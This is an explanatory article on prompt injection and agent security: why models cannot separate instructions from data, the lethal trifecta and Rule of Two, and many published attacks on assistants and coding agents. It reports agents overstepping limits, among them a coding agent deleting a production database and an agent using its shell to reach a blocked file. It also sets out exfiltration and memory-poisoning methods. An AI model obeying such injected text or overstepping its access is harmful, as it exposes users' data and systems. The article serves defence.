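# Security weaknesses in deployed AI systems, and giving those systems access to tools, machines and weapons

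## How an AI system acts on the world, and why outside text can steer it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. By itself it cannot send an email, delete a file or close a robot's gripper. Developers make these actions possible by connecting the model to tools, which are functions it can call to read or change something outside itself. Examples include a web search, a payment or a shell command (an instruction to a computer's operating system). When the model runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again, developers call it an agent. Mail assistants, coding assistants and some robots now work this way.

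An agent receives its orders in ordinary language, and much of the material it works on, such as emails, web pages and documents, is also in ordinary language. Anyone who can put words into that material may be able to change what the agent does. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for placing instructions in what a model reads so that it acts on them against the wishes of its owner or user.

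### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a company's mail assistant has two tools, one that searches the mailbox and one that sends messages. An employee asks it to find the printing firm's latest invoice and tell a colleague the amount. The model works from its context window, the single stretch of text and images that it reads before it produces its next output. Two guides for developers, OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, describe nearly the same sequence:

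1. The application fills the context window with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, and a description of each tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model outputs a structured request: the name of the search tool and the words to search for.
3. Ordinary software reads that request and runs the search.
4. The same software adds the result, here the text of the invoice email, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
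5. The model reads the longer context window and either requests another tool, here the one that sends mail, or gives a final answer.

Anthropic writes that the model "never runs anything on its own". An agent acts on the world only in step 3, through code that a person can change. That code can also check or refuse a request.

Outside text enters at step 4. Someone outside the company wrote the invoice email, which is now in the same context window as the employee's request and the developer's rules. The context window also contains the tool descriptions. OpenAI inserts these into the system message, so whoever writes a tool's description also writes part of the text the model treats as instructions.

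For web search, page fetching and a few other tools, Anthropic runs steps 3 and 4 on its own servers instead of in the customer's code. One request may set off several searches before the customer's application receives a response. This saves the customer work, but the application normally can't inspect a web page before the model reads it.

### The same loop in a coding agent and a robot

The mail assistant becomes a coding agent if its tools instead run shell commands and edit files. These tools return program output, error messages and the contents of files to the context window, and strangers wrote many of those files.

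Letting a model control a robot requires only another change of tools. Google's *Task orchestration*, a guide to its Gemini Robotics ER models, gives an example in which the model receives a photograph of a table, a request to put a blue block in an orange bowl, and two functions. One function moves the arm to given coordinates and the other opens or closes the gripper. In the sample run, the model calls these functions to open the gripper, lower it over the block, close it, lift the block, carry it to the bowl and let go. The software returns a result after each call and stops the loop after at most 15 steps. The robot in this example is a mock that only prints its movements. The sample code reports "success" to the model whatever happens, so a developer who used it with a real arm would have to supply real feedback.

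Published research shows how AI models can control robots. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), the model receives camera images, the robot's state and a short history of its earlier decisions, then chooses the next movement. Separate software turns that choice into commands for a simulated robot. The robot in *FEIJOA* (2026) runs on an off-the-shelf Google model, which works from a growing text record of its own messages, its tool calls and their results. Coding agents can also control robots. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), commercial coding agents wrote robot programs, ran them, read the traces of what went wrong and repaired the code. One of these agents, OpenAI's Codex, ran on a real two-armed robot and solved a Rubik's Cube. If text in a file misleads a coding agent that controls a robot, the robot can make the wrong movement.

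### Why the model has no enforced boundary

An LLM cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers mark which parts of the context window are the system prompt, the user's message and the tool results, but these markers are also text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model processes everything as one sequence despite the markers, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text. *ASIDE* (2025) explains that an ordinary LLM converts a token into the same numbers whether it appears in an instruction or in data. The word "send" therefore enters the model in the same form whether it comes from the employee's request or a stranger's email. Training can teach a model to give some parts of the context more weight than others, which helps, but nothing enforces this tendency.

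But developers also train these models to follow instructions, and a chatbot's instructions may come anywhere in the input. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, give an example that involves no attacker. They told a model that it was an email client, that it must never act on requests found in emails, and that it should summarise some emails. One of them, about a team-building event, asked the recipient for a quick confirmation. The model called the function that sends mail and confirmed.

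The same researchers proposed a way to measure the fault. Treat a model $g$ as a function of two inputs, an instruction and some data. Take a task $s$, a piece of data $d$ and a short extra request $x$, the probe. Then compare what the model produces when the probe sits in the data with what it produces when the probe sits in the instruction:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\big]$$

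$D$ measures how far apart the two output distributions are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many triples of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs together would score zero, because the probe's place would not affect the output.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues estimate it by checking answers for telltale words. In one test, the model must judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage ends with a probe, a request for the name of a group of crows. If the answer mentions a "murder" of crows, the model has obeyed the request instead of treating it as data. Among the cases where the telltale word appears when the probe is in the instruction, the score is the share where it does not appear when the probe is in the data. On 9,160 such items, no model they tried separated instructions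 from data well. Careful prompting and further training either helped little or made the models less useful. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and answered single questions with harmless probes, so the scores show a general tendency but cannot be used to estimate how often an attack on a current agent would succeed.

Training models to ignore every instruction outside the user's message would prevent much useful work, because that work depends on acting on what the model finds. A coding agent should follow the set-up steps in a project's own documentation, and an assistant told to "do what Dana asks in her last email" has to take instructions from an email. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks. They found that many defences look effective in standard tests because they suppress such instructions, but fail when the agent needs them. The problem therefore lies partly in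 the model and partly in the task, since the right boundary between instruction and data changes from one task to another.

### The comparison with SQL injection, and the confused deputy

A similar confusion has affected databases since the 1990s. A website asks a visitor for a username and pastes the answer into a command written in SQL, a language for working with databases. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead, the database may execute it, allowing the visitor to read or destroy the whole table of users. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. They send the command with a placeholder and supply the username separately, so the database engine treats the username as a value, whatever characters it contains.

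The phrase "prompt injection" appeared on Twitter in May 2022, the same month that Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was supposed to translate a sentence but obeyed an order inside it. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, which made the phrase common. Willison also wished for an interface that would take instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had such an interface. Text in its data field could still steer the model, which suggests that separate fields do little good if the model treats their contents alike.

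Within the week, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023, he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build an equivalent of the parameterised query on the LLMs of the day.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, has since gone further and called the comparison dangerous. In December 2025 David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the two flaws differ in kind. A database engine already treats executing an instruction and storing a value as different operations, and parameterised queries work by keeping the two apart. An LLM only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction to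 restore. Filters that look for attacks, training that ranks some text above other text, and markers around the data all try to add the distinction to a system that lacks it. He warned that security staff who think prompt injection is closely related to SQL injection will expect an equally good fix.

Zverev and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Computer scientists learned to separate commands from data in databases, and code from data in a computer's memory, and a formal definition might be a first step towards doing the same for LLMs. *ASIDE* takes a further step by altering the numbers that represent data tokens, which marks them as data from the model's first layer onward. This mark makes it easier for the model to avoid following instructions in the data, but a parameterised query makes it impossible for a database to run data as commands. David C's view is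 therefore the better guide for anyone connecting a system today, whether or not a later design removes the flaw.

He prefers a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate powers that somebody tricks into using them for a person who lacks them. The stranger who wrote the invoice email cannot open the company's mailbox, but the assistant can. If the stranger's text leads it to search for contracts and send them to him, he has in effect used its access. The mail system may not register a violation, because the assistant is allowed to search and send.

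Programmers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, for example by making it check on whose authority each request is made. But an LLM's tool request doesn't reliably show which piece of text prompted it, which is why David C calls the model "inherently confusable". He says that an injection can, at worst, do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, takes a software engineering perspective and similarly recommends treating the LLM as an untrusted code generator and assuming that it may follow any malicious instruction it receives.

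### Four kinds of weakness

Four weaknesses of LLMs should have separate names, because different people exploit them and they have different remedies. People often use "prompt injection" loosely for any attack on an LLM.

| Weakness | Who the attacker is | What access he needs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user working against the application's owner | The ordinary input box | The model follows the user's text over the owner's instructions |
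| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, often unknown to owner and user | A place to write that the agent will later read | The model uses the user's or owner's powers for the outsider |
| Jailbreak | A user working against the model's developer | The ordinary input box | The model does what its developer trained it to refuse |
| Ordinary software flaw | Anyone who can get a harmful input to the faulty code | A connection to that code, or an injection that makes the model pass the input along | The code runs commands or opens files that it should not |

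An early case of direct injection came three days after Willison's post. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and Willison recorded that users soon got it to recite its instructions and make absurd threats. The only harm was embarrassment to the owner, because the bot could only post replies.

Indirect injection is the more serious threat for agents, because the attacker needs no account and the victim is typically an honest user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. An attacker could leave text on a web page or in a code repository for a model to fetch, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the mail. When a user opened a page beside Bing Chat's sidebar, text on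 the page that was invisible to people could still affect the model. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's LLM to approve him for interview.

In a variant that is harder to carry out, the attacker tampers with components that others use to build the agent, such as its training data, the document collection it searches, or a plug-in. Wang and colleagues count this as a third route of injection, and researchers in most of the studies they surveyed assumed that these sources were trustworthy.

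Jailbreaks resemble direct injection because both involve a user typing something clever, but they differ in whose rule the user breaks, and this affects defence. Developers reduce jailbreaks by training a model to recognise harmful requests, whereas an injected request is often harmless in itself. Sending a confirmation email is a normal task for a mail client, and in the example from Zverev and colleagues it was wrong only because the wrong person asked for it. A model's record of refusing dangerous questions is therefore weak evidence of how it handles injected requests. Usage also varies. Dehghantanha lists jailbreaks under direct injection, so a buyer should ask what a vendor's figure for "prompt injection" includes.

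Ordinary software flaws don't depend on the model. A tool that pastes unchecked input into a shell command is faulty whoever supplies the input. Dehghantanha cites one study that found 19 flaws that let attackers run their own code, across 11 software frameworks for LLM applications. Such flaws can receive a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a programmer can fix them with a patch. Nobody can yet patch a model to stop outside text from steering it. A real attack may combine the two weaknesses, using prompt injection to send harmful input to a faulty tool, which then does the damage.

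### What has changed since 2023

The systems that Greshake and colleagues attacked were mostly used for chat, search and code completion. Their demonstrations included stealing data and spreading injected text from one mailbox to the next, and they expected the risk to grow as models acted with less oversight. Agents have since begun to act with less oversight, and they now commonly hold credentials, such as passwords and the access tokens that programs use to identify themselves to each other. Dehghantanha lists these credentials among an attacker's possible targets. An agent that holds a token can use it at any step without asking its owner again.

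Agents also work for longer than chatbots, sometimes for hours on a single task, and they read far more untrusted text. If each injected instruction has an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding, an agent that encounters a hundred of them has about a 63 percent chance of following at least one ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Real encounters are not independent, and most pages contain no attack, but the calculation shows why a failure rate that would be tolerable in a chatbot may not be in an agent that runs for hours.

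Some agents also keep notes, so one run can affect later ones. In the robot-programming system of Lu and colleagues, agents save the repairs they discover to a shared library, and later agents read the entries as guidance. Before an entry is saved, a second agent tests whether it works, and a coordinating agent checks that it uses only permitted functions. These are sensible quality checks, but an entry that worked and also carried an instruction from outside could pass both. Every later agent that retrieved the entry would then have that instruction in its context window.

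## Listing what a system can reach and who can influence it

An agent may follow instructions from anyone whose text reaches its context window. Before connecting an agent to its first tool, whoever is setting it up therefore needs to know, for every tool it will use, who could insert text through that tool and what they could then get the agent to do.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines three useful terms. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send data to. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible when all the controls are working. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing it can finish before a person or a separate control must make another, independent decision. Estimating the blast radius requires an inventory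 of the reachable surface.

### What to record for each tool

For each tool, the inventory should record what it reads, who could have written that material, what it can change, whether data can leave through it, and whether anyone can undo its effects.

People tend to trust whatever is in their own systems, so they can easily misjudge who wrote it. Salesforce, for example, lets a company put a form on its public website that saves enquiries straight into the customer database. In an attack that Noma Security made public in September 2025, its researchers used such a form to leave instructions for Salesforce's AI agent, which followed them when an employee asked about the enquiry (Willison, 2026). Anything that an outsider could have written or altered is untrusted content, wherever the company stores it. A scan of the tools will not reveal which content is untrusted, so someone who knows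 the business has to identify it. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) defines ten dangerous combinations of powers in agents' add-ons, such as being able to both read files and send data over the network, but leaves untrusted content out of the definitions because exposure depends on how an attack arrives.

A list of the changes a system can make needs more detail than one row per service. Searching support tickets, editing them and administering the ticket system carry different risks, and OpenAI advises against treating approval of a familiar service as approval of everything it offers. An update can also add a write action to a connector that could previously only read, so each row needs an owner who reviews it when the tool changes.

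The routes by which data can leave a system are harder to spot. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. Retrieval tools can also leak data, because a request for a web page carries information to the server that receives it. The search tool in Notion's agent accepted full web addresses, and a researcher showed that hidden text in a PDF could make the agent put client data into an address and submit it to the tool. Messages to an agent's own user can leak data too. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. When the user opened such an email, images in it could send data to an outside server.

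The last column covers whether damage can be undone. A read-only tool changes no data, but if it exposes a patient list to a stranger, nobody can take the list back. For deletions, the owner should find out where the backups are and whether the agent can delete those too.

Two other facts concern the agent as a whole: whether it keeps a memory between sessions, and whether the developer or the model decides the order of steps. Kim and colleagues include both among their design dimensions.

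### Indirect reach

The systems behind an agent's tools usually check an account or access token and allow whatever it permits. If a tool is general enough to use all of an account's permissions, the agent can reach everything the account can. An inventory copied from the tool list will miss this indirect access.

The row for a shell should list everything that its operating-system account can read, run or contact, because an agent can use the shell to get around limits on its other tools. By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity does not open files on a project's ignore list. The security firm PromptArmor planted instructions on a web page that told the agent to collect credentials from such a file. According to Willison, two file-reading tools were blocked, and the model then used the shell to print the file.

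If an employee has signed in to the bank and the payroll site, an agent that controls their browser can generally act on both as that employee.

An agent's credentials can let it reach more than its operators realise, even when no attacker is involved. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch in a test environment and used a token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. The volume also held the recent backups. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* adds that the company had not realised the token allowed this, and cautions that some details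 come from the chatbot's own account. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) argues that even a cooperative agent can go beyond its assignment because its credential lets it. The inventory should therefore list every credential the agent could find, including those in files on the same machine, and the most damaging action each one permits.

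### The lethal trifecta

Some dangers appear only when the rows are read together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the best-known combination:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to an attacker.

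His rule is to avoid combining all three, because an attacker can easily trick an agent that has them into fetching private data and handing it over. Security researchers call this kind of theft "exfiltration".

Applying the rule reveals dangers that reviewing each tool separately would miss. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines a case, reported by Snyk Labs, involving two servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. One server fetches web pages and the other converts files to text. When a user asks for a summary of a page, hidden instructions on the page lead the agent to read a local file through the second server and send its contents out through the first, although each call looks valid by itself. A single server can create the same danger. Willison points to GitHub's MCP server,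 which could read public issues written by anyone, open private code repositories, and publish their contents in a pull request (a proposed code change).

Removing any one of the three stops the attack. Willison thinks the route for sending data out is usually the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts this route by limiting outbound network requests. OpenAI warns that injected text can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate, and its security chief concedes that the mode reduces functionality somewhat.

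A buyer who hears a vendor use the phrase "lethal trifecta" should ask which three properties the vendor means. TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* notes that some analysts substitute other properties, such as the power to reconfigure systems. Willison's version covers only data theft, so checking for it would miss the risk that injected text could lead an agent to delete a database.

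### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta widened the rule to cover such damage. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent "must satisfy no more than two" of these properties within a session:

- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **[B]** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally.

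"Change state" means altering something outside the model, for example by overwriting a file or making a payment. If an agent needs all three properties for a task and cannot start a new session with a fresh context window, it should not run autonomously. It needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant. An [AB] version can read anything but can send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. An [AC] version can read and send freely but works in a test environment with no sensitive data. A [BC] version can access sensitive data and send freely but reads mail only from trusted senders. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web as [AC], then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It should also lose the ability to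 alter those systems, because text from the web is still in its context window.

The rule covers the injected deletion that the trifecta leaves out, because deleting a database changes state. But whether an agent satisfies the rule depends on what its owner counts as sensitive. Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an [AC] agent should be able to change only things that don't matter. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading largely answers the objection, but it requires the owner to classify every system correctly.

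### Harm that passes both rules

A hypothetical warehouse arm reads parcel labels and moves parcels. It holds no private data and sends nothing out, so the trifecta does not apply. It has [A] because strangers write the labels, and [C] because it moves things. An owner who thinks of "sensitive systems" as databases would classify it as [AC] and approve it, although a misleading label might make it swing into a worker. Anything that can injure someone should count as a sensitive system under [B].

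Even then, an arm that reads only the owner's labels would pass as [BC], and a model error could still cause the same injury. The reports on PocketOS also describe a mistake rather than an injection, and an agent that reads only trusted text can make the same mistake while following the rule. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the things its rule does not address. Running up costs is another harm that needs no private data. Kim and colleagues note that attackers can push an agent into endless loops or expensive calls.

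The Rule of Two is applied per session, but an agent's memory can carry untrusted content from one session to the next. If an agent saves a note after reading a stranger's web page on Monday, then opens the accounts on Tuesday with that note in memory, both sessions might satisfy the rule when judged separately. The inventory should therefore list such a note as untrusted content.

### An invented example: a clinic's office assistant

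Suppose a small clinic wants an AI assistant to read its shared inbox, look up appointments and send replies. The lookup tool signs in to the scheduling system as the receptionist and passes on any command the model writes, so the model can also book and cancel appointments. Patients can book online through a form that asks the reason for their visit.

| Tool | What it reads | Who could have written that | What it can change | Can data leave through it? | Can anyone undo the effects? |
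|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | All messages and attachments, including test results | Anyone who knows the address | Whether a message appears as read | Yes, if opening a message loads images from outside | Not if data has left |
| Look up appointments | Names, times and reasons for visits | Staff, and anyone using the booking form | Nothing by design; any booking through the receptionist's account | Not directly | Staff can restore a booking if they notice in time |
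| Send reply | The model's draft | The model, influenced by everything it has read | What the recipient believes and does | Yes, to any address | No |

With all three tools, a stranger's email could lead the assistant to look up other patients' visits and send him the list. Both rules flag this. The table also shows that the inbox and reply tools are enough to leak data, because the inbox contains private data as well as strangers' messages. Lookup and reply are also dangerous together, because the text in the booking form comes from outside.

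An assistant that has the inbox and lookup tools but can't reply is dangerous in a different way. An email could lead it to cancel a day's appointments through the receptionist's account. If no data can leave, the trifecta doesn't cover this case, but the Rule of Two does, because the assistant has all three properties the rule lists.

Removing tools has a price. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* argues that the powers people most want from an agent are the ones that make it dangerous, and that pilot projects fail when limits leave the agent ineffective. For the clinic, the trade looks like this:

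| Tool removed | What the clinic loses | What danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Staff must open every message and put the question to the assistant | Text from the booking form, or from an email that staff paste in, can steer it |
| Look up appointments | The assistant can give opening hours but cannot tell most patients when to come | The inbox still holds private data that a reply could carry out |
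| Send reply | A receptionist must check and send each draft, so patients get no answers at night | Drafts may be wrong, and the assistant can still alter bookings |

Removing the send tool keeps the most useful work, provided the clinic also gives the assistant its own account in place of the receptionist's. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of agents in healthcare, recommends treating an agent as a new kind of user with its own access controls and logging. An account that can only read appointment times would stop the assistant from cancelling appointments or seeing the reasons for visits. The clinic should also block outside images in messages and drafts. The assistant would then be an [AB] agent, and the main remaining danger would be that a receptionist sends a bad draft without reading it.

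If the clinic wants answers at night, it could narrow the tools instead of removing one. Ordinary software could start a fresh session for each email, give the model only that message and the matching patient's appointment times, and send the reply only to the address in that patient's record. A stranger could no longer obtain a patient's details this way, but might still forge a patient's address and cause the assistant to send that patient false advice in the clinic's name. Using fixed wording for the automatic replies would prevent this, but the assistant could then answer only questions the clinic had anticipated.

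## How AI assistants and coding agents are attacked

An inventory shows where a stranger's text could reach an agent. Security researchers have tried most of these routes on widely used products, and many of the attacks worked. The researchers usually tell the vendor and wait for a fix before publishing, so a published attack proves that a weakness existed but not necessarily that anything was stolen. A fix tends to close only one route. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot "solve" this problem and move on.

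### Fetched content

An assistant that answers questions from a company's files normally searches them first, then adds the best matches to its context window. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The matches can include emails from strangers.

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, became public in June 2025. The attacker sent an email, Copilot's search placed it beside internal material, and private data left the victim's company. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 36 attacks and studies, classes the attack as "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to open or click anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

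Other office assistants had similar weaknesses. In August 2024, researchers used a message in a public Slack channel to make Slack's assistant reveal data from private channels. In an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, published in December 2025, the attacker only had to share a document or calendar invitation with the victim.

Agents that control a browser encounter untrusted content on almost every page. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes tests of Perplexity's AI browser. In one attack, a web page included a fake user request that authorised sharing personal data. A second page relied on this false authorisation, and the agent opened Gmail, copied the messages and submitted them to an outside address. Perplexity's security lead says the company closed the gaps before launch.

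If the agent can also run code, an attacker may gain control of the computer it works on. In 2026 the research group Salt Labs tested Manus, a general-purpose agent, through its connection to Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus spotted a plainly worded injection and warned its user, but the researchers noticed that it had begun to follow the instructions before a safety check interrupted it. They next sent harmless code in an unusual encoding. Manus decoded the text, apparently to read it, and in doing so ran the code on the server where the agent operates before it gave any warning.

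Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and says the attack no longer works. Its test code did nothing harmful, but an earlier attack shows what an attacker can do with control of such a server. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how an injection led Manus to reveal the address and password of its own development machine. The attacker could then use the machine and read any documents, code and secrets on it. The researcher told the company on 1 June 2025, but when he published he still did not know what it had committed to fix.

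### Tool descriptions and MCP servers

An agent usually has the descriptions of its tools in its context window before it calls any of them, so a malicious description can affect how the agent uses its other tools even if it never calls the tool described. Researchers call this tool poisoning. Reading every description before connecting an MCP server gives some protection, but the server's operator can change the descriptions later.

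Brodt and colleagues describe a demonstration from April 2025 in which a malicious MCP server stole users' conversations with their agents. A developer's conversations may contain source code, passwords and plans. The server did what its operator wanted, so the vendor had no faulty program to patch, and the customer's remedy is to disconnect the server.

Even if an MCP server is not malicious, it can pass on text that is. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used MCP servers to fetch data from services such as Slack and GitHub. Aim Labs, which had also found EchoLeak, showed that an injection in the fetched data could make Cursor run an attacker's commands on the programmer's computer. The vulnerability, CVE-2025-54135, also bypassed Cursor's approval step. CyberScoop reports that Aim Labs told Cursor about it on 7 July 2025 and that a patch appeared in version 1.3 a day later. Older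 versions remain vulnerable.

Some coding agents could give themselves new tools. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists attacks that the researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. One of them led a coding agent called Amp to edit its own settings file, where it could allow new commands and add new MCP servers. Amp's developers fixed this. The same list includes an ordinary software flaw in Anthropic's MCP server for reading files. The server checked only whether a folder's path began with the permitted path, so a request could reach other folders whose paths began the same way.

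An owner who checks that an agent's list of tools is safe should also check whether the agent can edit the file that contains the list, because the list could change later.

### Stored memory

An assistant's memory can carry an attacker's instructions from one conversation into the next.

The security company Radware found that this was possible in ChatGPT and announced the weakness, ZombieAgent, on 8 January (Radware, 2026). OpenAI had already taken precautions against such attacks. Once ChatGPT had used a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail), it could not use its memory in the same chat, and it would not open an attacker's web address stored in memory.

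Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how researchers got around both precautions. They prepared a file with hidden instructions. When a user shared it with ChatGPT, the assistant saved two rules to its memory. One made it read a particular email from the attacker before it answered any message. The other made it save whatever sensitive information the user mentioned. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory after a connector, but it could still read its memory first and then use a connector to fetch the email. The harmful instructions were in the email, so the stored rule did not need to contain a web address.

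The researchers also had to get the data out. In earlier attacks, ChatGPT had added stolen text to the end of an attacker's web address and then opened that address. OpenAI stopped this by letting ChatGPT open only the exact addresses it was given. Radware's email supplied many addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the matching ones in order.

A list of approved destinations can also fail because a web domain on it has expired. In the Salesforce attack that began with a public enquiry form, one approved domain had expired, and Brodt and colleagues report that an attacker could buy it for $5.

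With these methods, Radware needed only one shared file to keep stealing data from a user's conversations and connected accounts. It also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Another version of the attack spread by email. ChatGPT collected addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to Radware's server, which emailed the same instructions to each address. Recipients were at risk only if they also let ChatGPT read their email.

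Radware reported its findings on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Fixing a vulnerability of this kind does not necessarily remove a rule that an attacker has already saved, so users should also check what their assistant has stored.

### Add-on packages and the software supply chain

Many agents accept add-ons called skills, which are written instructions for a task, often with scripts that the agent can run. A user who installs a skill lets its author put text in the agent's context window and, in many cases, code on the computer. In January 2026 researchers demonstrated the danger on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. According to the survey by Brodt and colleagues, the attack used a skill in the form of a Word document to steal the user's files.

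OpenClaw is a clear example of the problem because people run it on their own machines, connect it to their own accounts and extend it with skills from a public marketplace, ClawHub. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, published when the agent had an earlier name, a researcher advised users to check who maintains a skill and what files it contains, and not to install one just because it is popular.

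The marketplace displays security audits, but a buyer has to read the full text as well as the result. ClawHub's listing for *Manus AI Agent* shows "Pass" from an audit of 12 May 2026, but the text underneath classifies the skill as suspicious. Its script pastes unchecked input into shell commands and can write files where it should not. The auditors add that the skill's settings prevent the model from starting it unprompted, which lowers the risk. This looks like careless programming, and nothing in the audit suggests that anyone used the skill to attack its users.

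OpenClaw is also open to injection through ordinary messages. *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration* (Bansal) reports that the security company Imperva found the agent did not mark shared contacts and location pins as untrusted before passing them to the model, so an attacker could use them to run code. OpenClaw's developers patched this in version 2026.4.23. Another company, Varonis, sent a single email that led an OpenClaw agent to forward customer data and mock cloud credentials to an outside address. *BrokenClaw Part 7* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported in June that OpenClaw running a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, would still give an attacker control of the machine when asked to summarise an email.

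Coding agents add a further risk because other people install the software these agents write. In August 2025, Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack on the software supply chain, the route by which code reaches its users, through the coding agent GitHub Copilot. Disguised instructions in a GitHub issue (a public bug report or feature request) led Copilot to insert a backdoor into the project. Brodt and colleagues note that the change could pass human code review. Everyone who later installed the project would have received the backdoor, even if they had never used an AI agent. Fixing Copilot would not remove the backdoor from a project that had already accepted it.

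Attackers can also get into the chain by stealing the keys that coding agents hold. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that agents from the three companies gave away keys after reading text planted on GitHub. The text was in a pull request title for Anthropic's agent, and in issues and issue comments for Google's and GitHub's agents. The companies paid the researchers, but none of them assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. A team that has pinned an older version may therefore never learn that it is exposed, and its vulnerability scanner will not flag the problem.

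Automatic safety checks can also block an agent's attempt to stop an attack. Willison describes Rehberger's attack on Claude Code in auto mode, in which software approves or blocks commands without asking the user. Rehberger tricked the agent into downloading an archive and running code that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

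### Links that start or configure an agent

A web address can include input for the page it opens, such as a search term. If an agent's page automatically submits that input to the agent, the person who wrote the link can give instructions to the agent of anyone who clicks it.

The security company Zenity published *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* on 23 July 2026. It describes an attack Zenity named AgentForger, in which one link created a new agent. OpenAI's Workspace Agents let employees build agents by giving instructions to an AI builder. A link to ChatGPT's own website could contain those instructions, and the page ran them without asking the employee to confirm.

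The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes a demonstration in which the builder connected the new agent to the mail, chat and storage accounts that the employee had already authorised. It changed every permission setting to "Never ask" and scheduled the agent to run every five minutes. Each time it ran, the agent checked the employee's inbox for tasks from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results. Even the preview acted on the real accounts.

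Zenity used this agent to obtain a draft merger document, an export of employees' pay and a database password posted in Slack. It also used the agent to send messages in the employee's name, including a request to approve a $242,500 transfer. The attack worked only on employees who were signed in, had access to Workspace Agents and had authorised at least one outside service. Many of the product's normal users meet these conditions.

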